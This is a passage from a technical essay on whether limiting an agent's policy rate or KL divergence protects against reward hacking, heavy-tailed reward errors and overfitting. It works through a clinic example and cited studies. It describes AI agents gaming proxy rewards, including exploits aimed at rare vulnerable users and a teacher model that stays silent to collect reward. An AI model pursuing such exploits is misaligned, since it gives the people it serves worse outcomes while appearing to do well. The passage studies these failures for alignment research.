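Because of the square root, the guarantee weakens quickly as the cap loosens. At 0.01 bits the extra error is at most 6% of the range M, at 0.1 bits 19%, and at 1 bit 59%. Beyond 2 nats, or 2.89 bits, the formula allows more than M, which is no limit at all, because no two averages can differ by more than the full range. (Language models exceed 2 nats by a wide margin.)

The clinic satisfies the bound under both readings. If the matched drugs are the exploits, a matched drug has an error of 1 when given to a patient who wants it, and every other prescription has an error of 0. With a cap of 1 bit, the doctor's average error is 0.51. Shuffling the same prescriptions among patients at random would reduce it to 0.13, because only a quarter of the matched drugs would reach patients who want them. The difference is 0.38, and the bound allows 0.59. With no cap, the difference is 0.75 and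 the bound allows 0.83.

Suppose the exploit is the general remedy, a useless sedative whose error is 0.8 for every patient. Shuffling the prescriptions doesn't change the error, so the doctor has no more error than the marginal policy at any cap. At a cap of 0 bits, the doctor gives every patient the sedative and still satisfies the guarantee.

### The error that no cap limits

This failure is general. A policy that always takes the same action has a rate of 0 bits, so every cap permits it, even if that action has the largest possible proxy error on every observation. The marginal policy can therefore have any error that the reward allows, and the guarantee limits only the error that the agent adds by looking at its observations.

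The bound can be rearranged to show that the capped policy's true reward is at least its proxy reward, minus the average error of its marginal policy, minus M × √(I/2). The first term is easy to observe and the cap controls the third, but the designer has to measure the second. For a chatbot, the designer could take a batch of its answers, reassign them to prompts at random and score the mismatched pairs with the proxy reward. Almost all of these answers ought to be useless, so a high average score would suggest exploits that work on any prompt. The same test couldn't be run on real patients, because it would mean giving them treatments chosen for other patients.

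A fixed reference policy provides a firmer starting point because its error can't change during training. If the reference ignores the observation, divergence from it includes both the policy rate and how far the agent's marginal has moved from the reference, so Wahi's bound covers both. Suppose the general remedy is the exploit and the reference doctor gives each of the five drugs to a fifth of patients at random, for an average error of 0.16. Limiting the divergence to 0.1 nats would keep any trained doctor's error below 0.34. The doctor who gives everyone the sedative has an error of 0.8 and a divergence of 1.61 nats, so the limit excludes that doctor. A rate cap doesn't, because it doesn't penalise movement of the marginal.

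### Straying farther can be safer

Neither bound means that an agent confined to a smaller region is less exploitable. Wahi shows this with three possible outputs and a base policy that picks each of them a third of the time. The true reward is always 0. The proxy reward is 1 for the second output and 0 for the other two, so the average proxy error is just the probability of the second output. Wahi compares two small classes of policies:

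| Class | Policies in it | Largest KL divergence from the base | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The base, and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.280 nats | 0.33 |
| B | The base, and (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) | 0.013 nats | 0.40 |

Class A strays about twenty times as far but is less exploitable, because its second policy moves away from the faulty output while class B's moves towards it. The bound holds for both classes, but it gives only an upper limit on error, so it can't rank them by exploitability. This example has no observation, so all these policies have a rate of 0 bits and a rate cap would treat them alike.

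Unlike with Wahi's two classes, a looser cap permits every policy that a tighter one does, so loosening the cap cannot shrink the largest error among the permitted policies. But an agent picks the permitted policy with the most proxy reward, which need not be the one with the most error. When the general remedy is the exploit in the clinic, the largest possible error is 0.8 under every cap, but the error of the policy that the agent picks falls from 0.8 to 0 as the cap loosens.

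How hacking develops also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. Wahi's second illustration has five outputs and a base policy that earns an average true reward of 0.31. One faulty proxy overrates two poor outputs that the base policy rarely produces. As optimisation gets stronger, true reward first rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Another faulty proxy overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time, and true reward falls from the start. Stopping early would help with the first proxy, but would only limit the damage with the second.

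In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that rules out, in a strict sense, making a reasonable proxy safe with a sufficiently tight cap. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem covers any set of policies with "volume", meaning that it contains some policy along with all the policies close enough to it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy.

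The policies under any cap above 0 bits form such a set. A doctor who picks drugs at random without looking has a rate of 0, and small enough changes to that policy in any direction keep the rate under the cap. A cap therefore can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable. This conclusion is limited, because the definition calls a proxy hackable if the two rewards rank any pair of policies differently, even a pair that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

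### Rare behaviour costs few bits

The policy rate is an average over observations, so an agent can behave very differently on a few of them while barely raising the rate. Suppose a doctor gives the general remedy to 999 patients in 1,000 and a dangerous opioid to the one who will write a glowing review for it. The opioid is 1,000 times as likely for that patient as it is overall, which amounts to 9.97 bits, or 0.0100 bits when averaged over all patients. The other prescriptions add 0.0014 bits, because the general remedy is slightly more likely for those patients than it is overall. The total is 0.011 bits, compared with 2 bits for always prescribing the matched drug. If only one patient in a million gets the opioid, the total falls to 0.00002 bits.

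This calculation doesn't include the harm. If each opioid prescription reduces true reward by 1,000, the average loss is 1 per patient, more than the general remedy is worth. The range bound still holds, but M is now at least 1,000, so 0.011 bits allows an extra average error of about 63. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proves a similar point about KL divergence between two language models. If the models differ by one nat in one context and agree in all others, the average divergence shrinks towards zero as that context becomes rarer, so no limit on the average can limit the largest divergence.

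By the same arithmetic, a chatbot needs 0.14 bits to single out 2% of users, as the therapy chatbot did, if it gives them one reply and everyone else another. Any cap loose enough to allow useful conversation also allows this. Tests that average over users can miss such behaviour too. Williams and colleagues found that with 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model's scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests no longer differed from the original model's.

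A capped agent may have enough bits for a rare exploit and still not use it, because other uses of the same bits may earn more. Suppose the doctor currently gives everyone the general remedy, and a new drug scores higher with a fraction q of patients but is useless for the rest. If the new drug starts with a tiny share of prescriptions, each round of the Blahut-Arimoto updates multiplies that share by roughly q × exp(β × gain), where the gain is the drug's extra score with the patients it helps. The share therefore grows only if the gain exceeds ln(1/q)/β.

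At β = 6.92, the value that goes with a 1-bit cap in the clinic, the required gains are:

| Share of patients for whom the drug scores higher | Gain needed for the doctor to use it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.57 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.00 |

The first row shows the matched drugs, each of which beats the general remedy by exactly 0.20 for a quarter of patients. If survey scores can't exceed 1, no drug can gain more than 0.20 over the general remedy, so the doctor ignores every exploit that works on much less than a quarter of patients. The designer doesn't need to know what the exploits are for this protection to work.

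The cap has two weaknesses. First, the gain an exploit must offer before the agent will use it grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity, so one that works once in a million times needs only twice the gain of one that works once in a thousand. A fault that occasionally produces an enormous score will easily exceed that threshold. Second, the cap applies equally to honest behaviour. A doctor under this cap would also ignore the correct treatment for any disease that affects one patient in a thousand, unless curing it raised the score by a full point.

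### Long sequences

So far each action has been a single prescription, but a language model builds its response token by token. By the chain rule for mutual information, the policy rate of the whole response is the sum of the information each token adds, given the tokens before it. If each of T tokens adds δ nats, the bound on extra error becomes M × √(Tδ/2). For a response of 4,096 tokens, the bound is 45% of the range at 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.0005 nats per token, it exceeds the full range and so excludes nothing.

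Li and colleagues encounter the same growth in a related problem. During training, developers estimate how much an update will improve a model from responses that a slightly different version of the model wrote, and theorists try to prove an upper limit on the error in that estimate. The classical limit grows with the square of the response's length. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, it is 1,677, when the largest possible reward is 1. A better argument gives a limit that grows with the length to the power 1.5 and is 35 in the same case. Even the tightest limit in their worked example is 4.1, which is more than the reward could ever change.

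Setting the limit per token gives longer responses a proportionally larger allowance. An experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is risky. A language model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

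The agent learned that if the teacher said nothing, the student gave an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half marks. Silence was unlikely under the base model, so the agent used much of its allowance on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model gave a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. A language model acting as judge rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

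When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total divergence allowance fixed, the share of empty messages did not fall, even though the divergence per token did. They conclude that developers should count total divergence. A rate cap would have been even weaker here, because a teacher who stays silent whatever the student writes has a policy rate of zero.

The range bound compares two policies on the same observations, but when actions change later observations, an agent that acts differently will soon observe different things. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The controller learns to give slightly less insulin at each step than a sensible base policy would, and the shortfalls accumulate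 until blood glucose is far outside the healthy range. Giving slightly less at every step need not make the doses depend any more closely on the controller's readings, so a rate cap could fail to prevent it.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared ways of keeping the controller close to the base policy, which had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Without a penalty, the controller's true reward fell to −599. Penalising differences in its choice of actions prevented that fall, but the best result, −73.4, was no better than the base policy's. Penalising differences in both its actions and the situations it reached gave −47.6. In a traffic simulation, action penalties did improve on the base policy. But the researchers prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true reward when actions have lasting effects. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent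 for a chatbot that gives a single reply to each prompt, but they differ once it holds long conversations or uses tools.

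## Is a capped policy robust to a wrong reward?

An agent held close to a fixed reference policy is robust to a wrong reward if the errors stay within a certain budget. This is the strongest formal argument for penalising information, and it doesn't require the designer to know where the errors are. But a rate cap replaces the fixed reference with the agent's own marginal policy, so an exploit that the agent uses everywhere falls outside the budget. With either reference, the argument fails if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are not very rare.

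### A game against an imaginary adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing a game. The agent chooses a policy π, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts a cost from the reward of each action, paying a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned this penalty into a budget. If π₀ is the reference policy and Δ(s,a) is the amount subtracted, the adversary may make any changes that satisfy, for every observation,

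Σ π₀(a|s) exp(β Δ(s,a)) ≤ 1, summing over actions

A negative Δ raises the reward. Because lowering one action's reward uses up budget, the adversary has to raise the reward of another action to compensate. The changes that hurt a given policy most are

Δ(s,a) = (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

so the adversary takes most from the actions that the agent has made much more likely than they were.

Suppose a reference doctor gives a new drug to 20% of patients and an old drug to the rest. The new drug scores 1.39 and the old one 0. With β = 2, the best penalised policy gives the new drug to 80% of patients. The adversary's best response is to subtract ½ × log(0.8/0.2), or 0.69, from the new drug's score and add 0.69 to the old drug's. This uses the whole budget, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Other doctors face different worst cases:

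| Share of patients given the new drug | Average score | Average score after the worst changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| 20% (copying the reference) | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The penalised policy has the best worst case. Both drugs score 0.69 after the adversary's changes, so the doctor can't gain by switching between them. Ortega and Lee proved that the optimal policy always has this property. It is typical of a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

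In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka extended the result to tasks with many steps and to any convex penalty. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) works in the other direction. It starts with a set of rewards that the designer considers possible and derives the penalty that protects against them.

The choice of reference affects the robustness analysis even when it doesn't affect the policy. An entropy bonus produces the same behaviour as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that omitting the reference from the formula makes the worst-case change (1/β) log π, which is never positive, so the adversary can only raise rewards. They say this omission led to an earlier, surprising conclusion that a stronger entropy bonus might make an agent less robust.

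### What the penalty guarantees

Real proxy errors can take the place of the adversary's changes, because true reward is proxy reward minus proxy error. Brekelmans and colleagues prove the resulting guarantee for tasks with many steps, but for a single decision it takes only a few lines. Write e(a) for the error of action a on some observation, and W for the average of exp(βe) under the reference:

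W = Σ π₀(a) exp(β e(a))

Dividing each term of this sum by W gives a new probability distribution, q(a) = π₀(a) exp(β e(a)) / W. The KL divergence of the policy from q can't be negative, and writing it out gives

KL(π‖π₀) − β × (average error under π) + log W ≥ 0

The average error is therefore at most (KL + log W)/β, which means that

true reward ≥ proxy reward − KL/β − (log W)/β

If W is at most 1, the last term cannot lower the bound, and true reward is at least proxy reward minus KL/β. The penalised agent maximises exactly this lower bound, so it chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward even though it optimises the wrong reward. With many observations, the same guarantee holds if the average of exp(βe) over observations and actions together is at most 1.

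This condition is demanding. It implies that the proxy must not overrate the reference policy's behaviour on average, so any overrated actions have to be balanced by underrated ones. It also limits the error of each action separately. If the reference takes an action with probability p, that action's term alone is p × exp(βe), so its error can't exceed log(1/p)/β. At β = 3 the limits are:

| How often the reference takes the action | Largest error allowed |
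|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 2.30 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1.54 |
| 1 time in 5 | 0.54 |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.23 |
| Always | 0 |

The guarantee holds even with large errors in the reward for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, because the agent would incur a large penalty for taking them often. Errors must be small for common actions, since the agent can take those often with almost no penalty.

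### Putting the marginal policy in the reference's place

The same derivation works if the agent's marginal policy replaces π₀. The average KL divergence then becomes the policy rate, and the guarantee becomes

true reward ≥ proxy reward − I(S;A)/β

which is the objective of an agent with a rate penalty. The condition changes too, because the average of exp(βe) is now taken under the agent's own action frequencies. As the agent takes an action more often, it moves down the table above, and the error that the guarantee tolerates on that action shrinks. An agent that always takes the same action is in the last row, where any positive error breaks the condition.

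In the clinic with five drugs, suppose again that the general remedy is a useless sedative, with a score of 0.8 and a true reward of 0. At β = 3, the doctor with a rate penalty gives it to everyone. The policy rate is zero, so the guarantee would put the true reward at 0.8 or more if its condition held. The condition fails because W is exp(2.4), or about 11. Including the term (log W)/β subtracts 0.8 and leaves a lower bound of 0, which is correct but offers no protection.

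A fixed reference doctor who gives each of the five drugs to a fifth of patients doesn't satisfy the strict condition either, because the sedative's error of 0.8 is still over the limit of 0.54. But with this reference, the penalised agent behaves as it would with an entropy bonus and gives the sedative to only 32% of patients.

In the game, an agent with a rate penalty chooses both its own policy and the adversary's budget, because its behaviour sets the reference. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary cannot lower that action's reward at all. The errors in an actual survey are not restricted in this way.

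### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee also needs W to be finite. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. If the errors are heavy-tailed under the reference, the average of exp(βe) is infinite for every positive β, so no penalty, however strict, satisfies this condition.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is a real weakness of KL penalties, not just a gap in the proof. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their main theorem shows that if a base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true reward is light-tailed,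 proxy reward can grow without bound as the KL divergence approaches zero, while true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's.

The proof makes rewards above some high level t more likely, raising their total probability to c/t for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average. To see what it costs, suppose true reward is always zero, so that all proxy reward is error. Let the probability of exceeding x be 1/x² in a heavy-tailed case (for x above 1) and exp(−x) in a light-tailed one, and set c to 10:

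| Rewards made more likely | Their new probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

In both rows, the change adds about 20 to the average error in the heavy-tailed case and about 10 in the light-tailed case. Targeting rarer and larger errors can produce the same increase of 20 with almost no divergence when the tail is heavy, but it does not reduce the divergence needed when the tail is light.

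A rate cap has the same weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give an example that concerns mutual information directly. An agent sees the values of n options and usually picks one at random, but with a small probability it picks the largest. Suppose the values are proxy errors, each with probability exp(−√x) of exceeding x, and the agent picks the largest with probability 1/log n. Their formula for the mutual information then gives the following rates:

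| Number of options | Probability of deliberately picking the largest error | Policy rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.85 bits | 10 |
| 1 million | 7% | 1.07 bits | 17 |
| 1 trillion | 4% | 1.22 bits | 31 |

Picking blindly gives an average error of 2. As options are added, the average error grows without limit while the policy rate stays below 1.44 bits.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

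A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. They tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model.

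Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Random samples seldom reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, while ordinary responses averaged 0.33. But the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a worse one may exist.

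Light tails alone don't guarantee that stronger optimisation will keep raising true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit, then true reward grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Independence is essential here. In a counterexample of theirs, true reward follows a standard bell curve. The proxy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre actions. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores therefore brings average true reward towards 1, and it never grows without bound. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but very high proxy scores favour actions whose true reward is close to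 1.)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which errors tend to be larger where true reward is smaller. The errors are light-tailed at each level of true reward but heavy-tailed overall. Under its distributions, actions with an error of 100 have an average true reward of 0.02, compared with 1 across all actions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that optimisation can do unlimited harm when the tail of the error depends on true reward. Such dependence seems likely in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it explains why true reward fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

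Their theorem shows that disastrous policies exist within a KL limit, but not that training will find them. They add that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe, so a designer could clip extreme scores. But clipping can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to keep a large loss from growing if its reward were the same for all losses beyond some size.

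### Limiting the largest departure

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, so a policy can make a few actions thousands of times as likely at little cost. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing it with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. For α above 1 it is

(1/(α−1)) × log Σ π₀(a) [π(a)/π₀(a)]^α

Raising the ratio to a power penalises large departures heavily even when they are rare. The researchers prove that limiting this divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards, including the one in the options example. The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as 1/x². Its bound also stays above zero when the policy equals the reference, so it rules out unlimited inflation of the reward but not a large error.

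To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a small reward model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. They gave the scores heavier tails by raising the size of each to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the stand-in for true reward rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Part of this improvement may come from a stricter limit, because the researchers gave every penalty the same weight and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence.

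Laidlaw and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. They prove that penalising this divergence over both the agent's actions and the situations it reaches can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their experiments, results were less sensitive to the penalty weight with chi-squared divergence than with KL divergence.

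A quantilizer goes further and limits the ratio π/π₀ itself. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so if harm is never negative, its average can't grow by more than the same factor.

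This guarantee holds even when the error is heavy-tailed, because it requires only that the average error under the base policy be finite. In the 1/x² example, the base policy's average error is 2, and a policy with a divergence of 0.082 nats raised it to about 22. A 0.9-quantilizer has a similar divergence, 0.105 nats, but its average error can't exceed about 2.2.

The bound can still permit a lot of harm. Suppose the clinic's matched drugs are the exploits, each with an error of 1, and the base doctor gives each of the five drugs to a fifth of patients at random. The base doctor's average error is then 0.2. A 0.2-quantilizer gives every patient the matched drug, so its average error is 1, exactly five times as much.

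The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no strategy gives a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization for the same gain in proxy reward. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than it is under the base distribution, an adversary can put all the hidden harm on that action. The proof assumes that the designer has overlooked only harms. If the overlooked effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer might drop an action with enormous hidden benefits, and only copying the base distribution would give any guarantee.

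MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. Quantilizing one decision with q = 0.5 can up to double the expected harm relative to the base distribution, so quantilizing ten successive decisions separately could multiply it by up to 1,024. Using the agent's own marginal policy as the base would defeat the purpose, because the limit on the ratio would then allow any harmful action that the agent takes in every state.

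### Does a moderate β protect a language model?

Pedro Ortega's note *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2024) applies the adversarial argument to language models. It recommends that β not be too large, because this "avoids e.g. overfitting to a potentially wrong reward function". The reference is the starting model, which the note calls the prior.

With a fixed prior and light-tailed errors, a capped policy is robust to a wrong reward to a degree that depends on β. For a response that the prior gives 1% of the time, the largest error allowed is 4.6 at β = 1 but only 0.46 at β = 10. A small β protects less against reward errors on responses that the model already gives often. At β = 1, the limit is only 0.69 for a response it gives half the time. If the errors are heavy-tailed, no positive β is small enough to protect against them.

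The note's training procedure raises a further problem because it changes the prior every round. Sampling directly from the policy for the target β can take a very long time, so the procedure uses a much smaller inverse temperature α. In each round, the model generates responses, and the procedure accepts each one with probability exp(α(R − R*)), where R is the response's reward and R* is the best available reward. It then fine-tunes the model on the accepted responses, and the fine-tuned model becomes the next round's prior. Training stops when every accepted response in a round also passes the same test with β in place of α.

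If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted responses exactly, each round multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(αR) and renormalises them. Reaching the target therefore takes β/α rounds. However, the procedure stops only when nearly all responses score close to the maximum, regardless of the number of rounds.

Suppose one response scores 1 and has a prior probability of 1%, and all others score 0. For β = 1, the correct policy gives the high-scoring response 2.7% of the time, a rate the procedure reaches after ten rounds at α = 0.1. With 100 accepted responses per round, the procedure almost always continues until the model gives that response more than 90% of the time, which corresponds to a β of at least 6.8 relative to the original model. If the high score is an error, the model then exploits it almost every time, even though the designer chose a moderate β. Stopping after β/α rounds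 would preserve the intended protection, because the total departure from the original model would match the chosen β.

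## Does the cap prevent overfitting to noisy or limited reward data?

A rate cap reduces overfitting when errors in the reward data make an action look too good on some observations and too bad on others. It does not help when an error makes one action look too good on every observation, because the agent can fit that error by always taking that action, which requires a policy rate of zero.

The doctor with forty survey forms prescribed an ointment for every similar rash because one patient happened to be in a good mood. A doctor overfits more when chance features of the data have more influence on which policy the doctor learns. This influence is separate from the policy rate, and either can be large while the other is small.

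### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, put a limit on overfitting in terms of this dependence on chance. They consider an analyst who computes many estimates from one data set and reports whichever looks most interesting. Write φᵢ for the i-th estimate, μᵢ for its average over repeated data sets, and T for the estimate that the analyst picks. If the noise in each estimate has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

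| average of (φ_T − μ_T) | ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T;φ))

Here I(T;φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice and the estimates. The averages μᵢ are fixed, so the estimates vary only because of noise, and I(T;φ) measures how much the choice depends on that noise. If the analyst decides what to report before seeing the data, I(T;φ) is zero and the reported estimate is unbiased.

Training an agent fits the same description. The options are the policies the agent could end up with, the estimates are their average rewards in the training data, and T is the policy that training selects.

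Suppose there are 1,000 equally good options, and the designer has one measurement of each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Every option is equally likely to have the highest score, so picking the one that does uses ln 1,000, or 6.91, nats of information. Under the bound, the chosen option's score overstates its real value by at most 3.72 on average. The actual average is 3.24.

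If each option is a constant action, such as giving one particular drug to every patient, the winning policy has a rate of 0 bits and so satisfies any cap. Its apparent advantage is still entirely noise, so no cap can prevent this overfitting.

The bound also shows when heavy use of data is harmless. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, an analyst measures many biological markers, picks the one that varies most between samples, and reports its mean. The choice depends entirely on the data, but in normally distributed data the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so I(T;φ) is zero and the reported mean has no bias. A strong signal also helps, because an option that is far better than the rest will be chosen in almost every repetition of the data, leaving noise little influence on the choice.

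### Scattered errors and shared errors

A cap can still reduce overfitting, because it limits how many separate noisy measurements the agent can exploit. Suppose an agent sees 100 observations equally often and has 10 actions. Each of the 1,000 combinations has a true reward of 0, and the agent has one measurement of each, with noise of standard deviation 1.

Without a cap, the agent picks the best-looking action for each observation. Under a cap of 0 bits, it picks the single action with the best average score. The table compares them when the noise is independent in every combination, and adds a case in which each action has one error that is the same for all observations:

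| Noise | Policy chosen | Policy rate | Information used about the noise | Limit on overstatement | Actual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Best action for each observation | 3.26 bits | 332 bits | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| Independent | Best constant action | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Shared across observations | Best constant action | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 2.15 | 1.54 |

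In the first row, the agent makes 100 separate choices, each time taking the highest of ten noisy scores. In the second row, it makes one choice among ten averages. Each average covers 100 independent errors, which mostly cancel and leave noise of only 0.1. The cap therefore reduces the overstatement by a factor of ten.

In the third row, averaging can't remove the error because all the forms for a drug share it. The clinic might have tried each drug on a different day, with patients in a better mood when the sun was shining. Every form for the drug tried on the sunniest day would then be too favourable, and collecting a hundred of them that day wouldn't help. The cap changes nothing here, because the same action looks best on every observation and even an uncapped agent would always choose it.

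Real errors are probably a mixture of scattered error, which the cap averages out, and shared error, which it leaves in place. If half of the variance is shared and half is scattered, the uncapped agent still overstates its reward by 1.54, and the agent with a constant action overstates it by 1.09. With only a tenth of the variance shared, the constant-action agent overstates its reward by 0.51, more than three times what it would with no shared error.

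A learned reward model can turn a chance pattern in limited data into a consistent error in the reward. Suppose the longer answer happened to be the better one in most of the comparisons used to train the model. It may then learn to reward length, and so overrate long answers to every prompt.

Russo and Zou's bound doesn't cover errors that would recur in fresh data, such as the high scores for antibiotics. These errors are part of μ, so a doctor could exploit them fully without any bias as Russo and Zou define it.

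### When less overfitting means more true reward

In these examples all actions are equally good, so overfitting makes the agent's score misleading but costs no true reward. To see the effect on true reward, keep the 100 observations, the 10 actions and the independent noise, but make some actions better than others:

| What is actually true | True reward, best-looking action for each observation | True reward, best-looking constant action |
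|---|---|---|
| One action is better by 0.5 on every observation | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Each action is better by 0.5 on a tenth of the observations | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Each action is better by 3 on a tenth of the observations | 2.71 | 0.30 |

In the first row, an advantage of 0.5 is hard to see in a single measurement with noise of 1, and the uncapped agent finds the right action on only 20% of observations. Averaging over 100 observations makes the advantage obvious, so the capped agent earns five times as much. In the second row, the uncapped agent is just as unreliable, but the capped agent does even worse because no single action is right for more than a tenth of the observations. In the third row, the signal is strong enough to rely on, and the cap discards most of it.

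A tight cap increases true reward when the right behaviour is simple and the reward data for each observation are noisy or limited. The best cap is looser when there are more data, because finer distinctions between observations become more reliable.

### A guarantee that contains the policy rate

Seldin, Auer and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*, proved a direct link between the policy rate and overfitting. A contextual bandit is a task in which the agent sees an observation, takes one action and learns the reward of that action only. The researchers measure a policy by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. With N observations and K actions, the gap between the regret estimated from data and the true regret grows at most with the square root of

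N × I(S;A) + K × (ln N + ln K)

divided by the number of rounds played and by the smallest probability with which the agent tried any action. The mutual information here treats all observations as equally common. As *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) points out, it takes the place of a KL divergence that bounds of this type contain.

The formula comes from counting policies. There are K^N ways to assign one of K actions to each of N observations, and any of these policies might look good by luck, but far fewer have a low rate. About exp(N × H) policies share a given set of action frequencies with entropy H nats, and H is the policy rate if the policy always takes the same action on the same observation. The second term covers the choice of frequencies.

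That second term matters in small problems. With 100 observations and 20 actions, it is 152, while the first term can't exceed 300. Lowering the rate from its maximum to zero therefore reduces the bound by only 42%. With 10,000 observations, the same change reduces it by 91%. Seldin and colleagues say the result is interesting when observations greatly outnumber actions.

The count can also go into Russo and Zou's bound. According to Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, Olivier Catoni proved in 2007 that the KL term in such bounds equals the mutual information between the data and what the learner chose, provided that the term uses the best possible prior. Any other prior makes it larger on average, so the expression above is an upper limit on the information used about the noise. If each combination of observation and action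 has one measurement with independent noise of standard deviation σ, this gives

average overstatement ≤ σ × √( 2 × [ I(S;A) + K(ln N + ln K)/N ] )

With 10,000 observations, 10 actions and σ = 1, the limit on overfitting is 0.15 at a rate of 0 bits, 0.40 at 0.1 bits, 1.19 at 1 bit and 2.15 without a cap. Capping the rate is therefore guaranteed to limit overfitting, but only if the errors are independent across observations. If the observations share the same error, the noise in the agent's average reward is σ rather than σ/√N, and the guarantee no longer holds.

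In *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Tishby (2012) used a bound from the same family to argue that policies that trade reward against information are robust to uncertainty in reward values. Like Russo and Zou's, such bounds do not protect against a survey that is wrong on average.

Seldin and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data with 100 observations and 20 actions. For each observation, the best action was rewarded 60% of the time and the others 50%. In the simplest version, one action was best for every observation. In the others, 3, 7 or 20 actions were each best for some group of observations. The agent used the policy formula from Blahut-Arimoto iteration, with a running average for the marginal.

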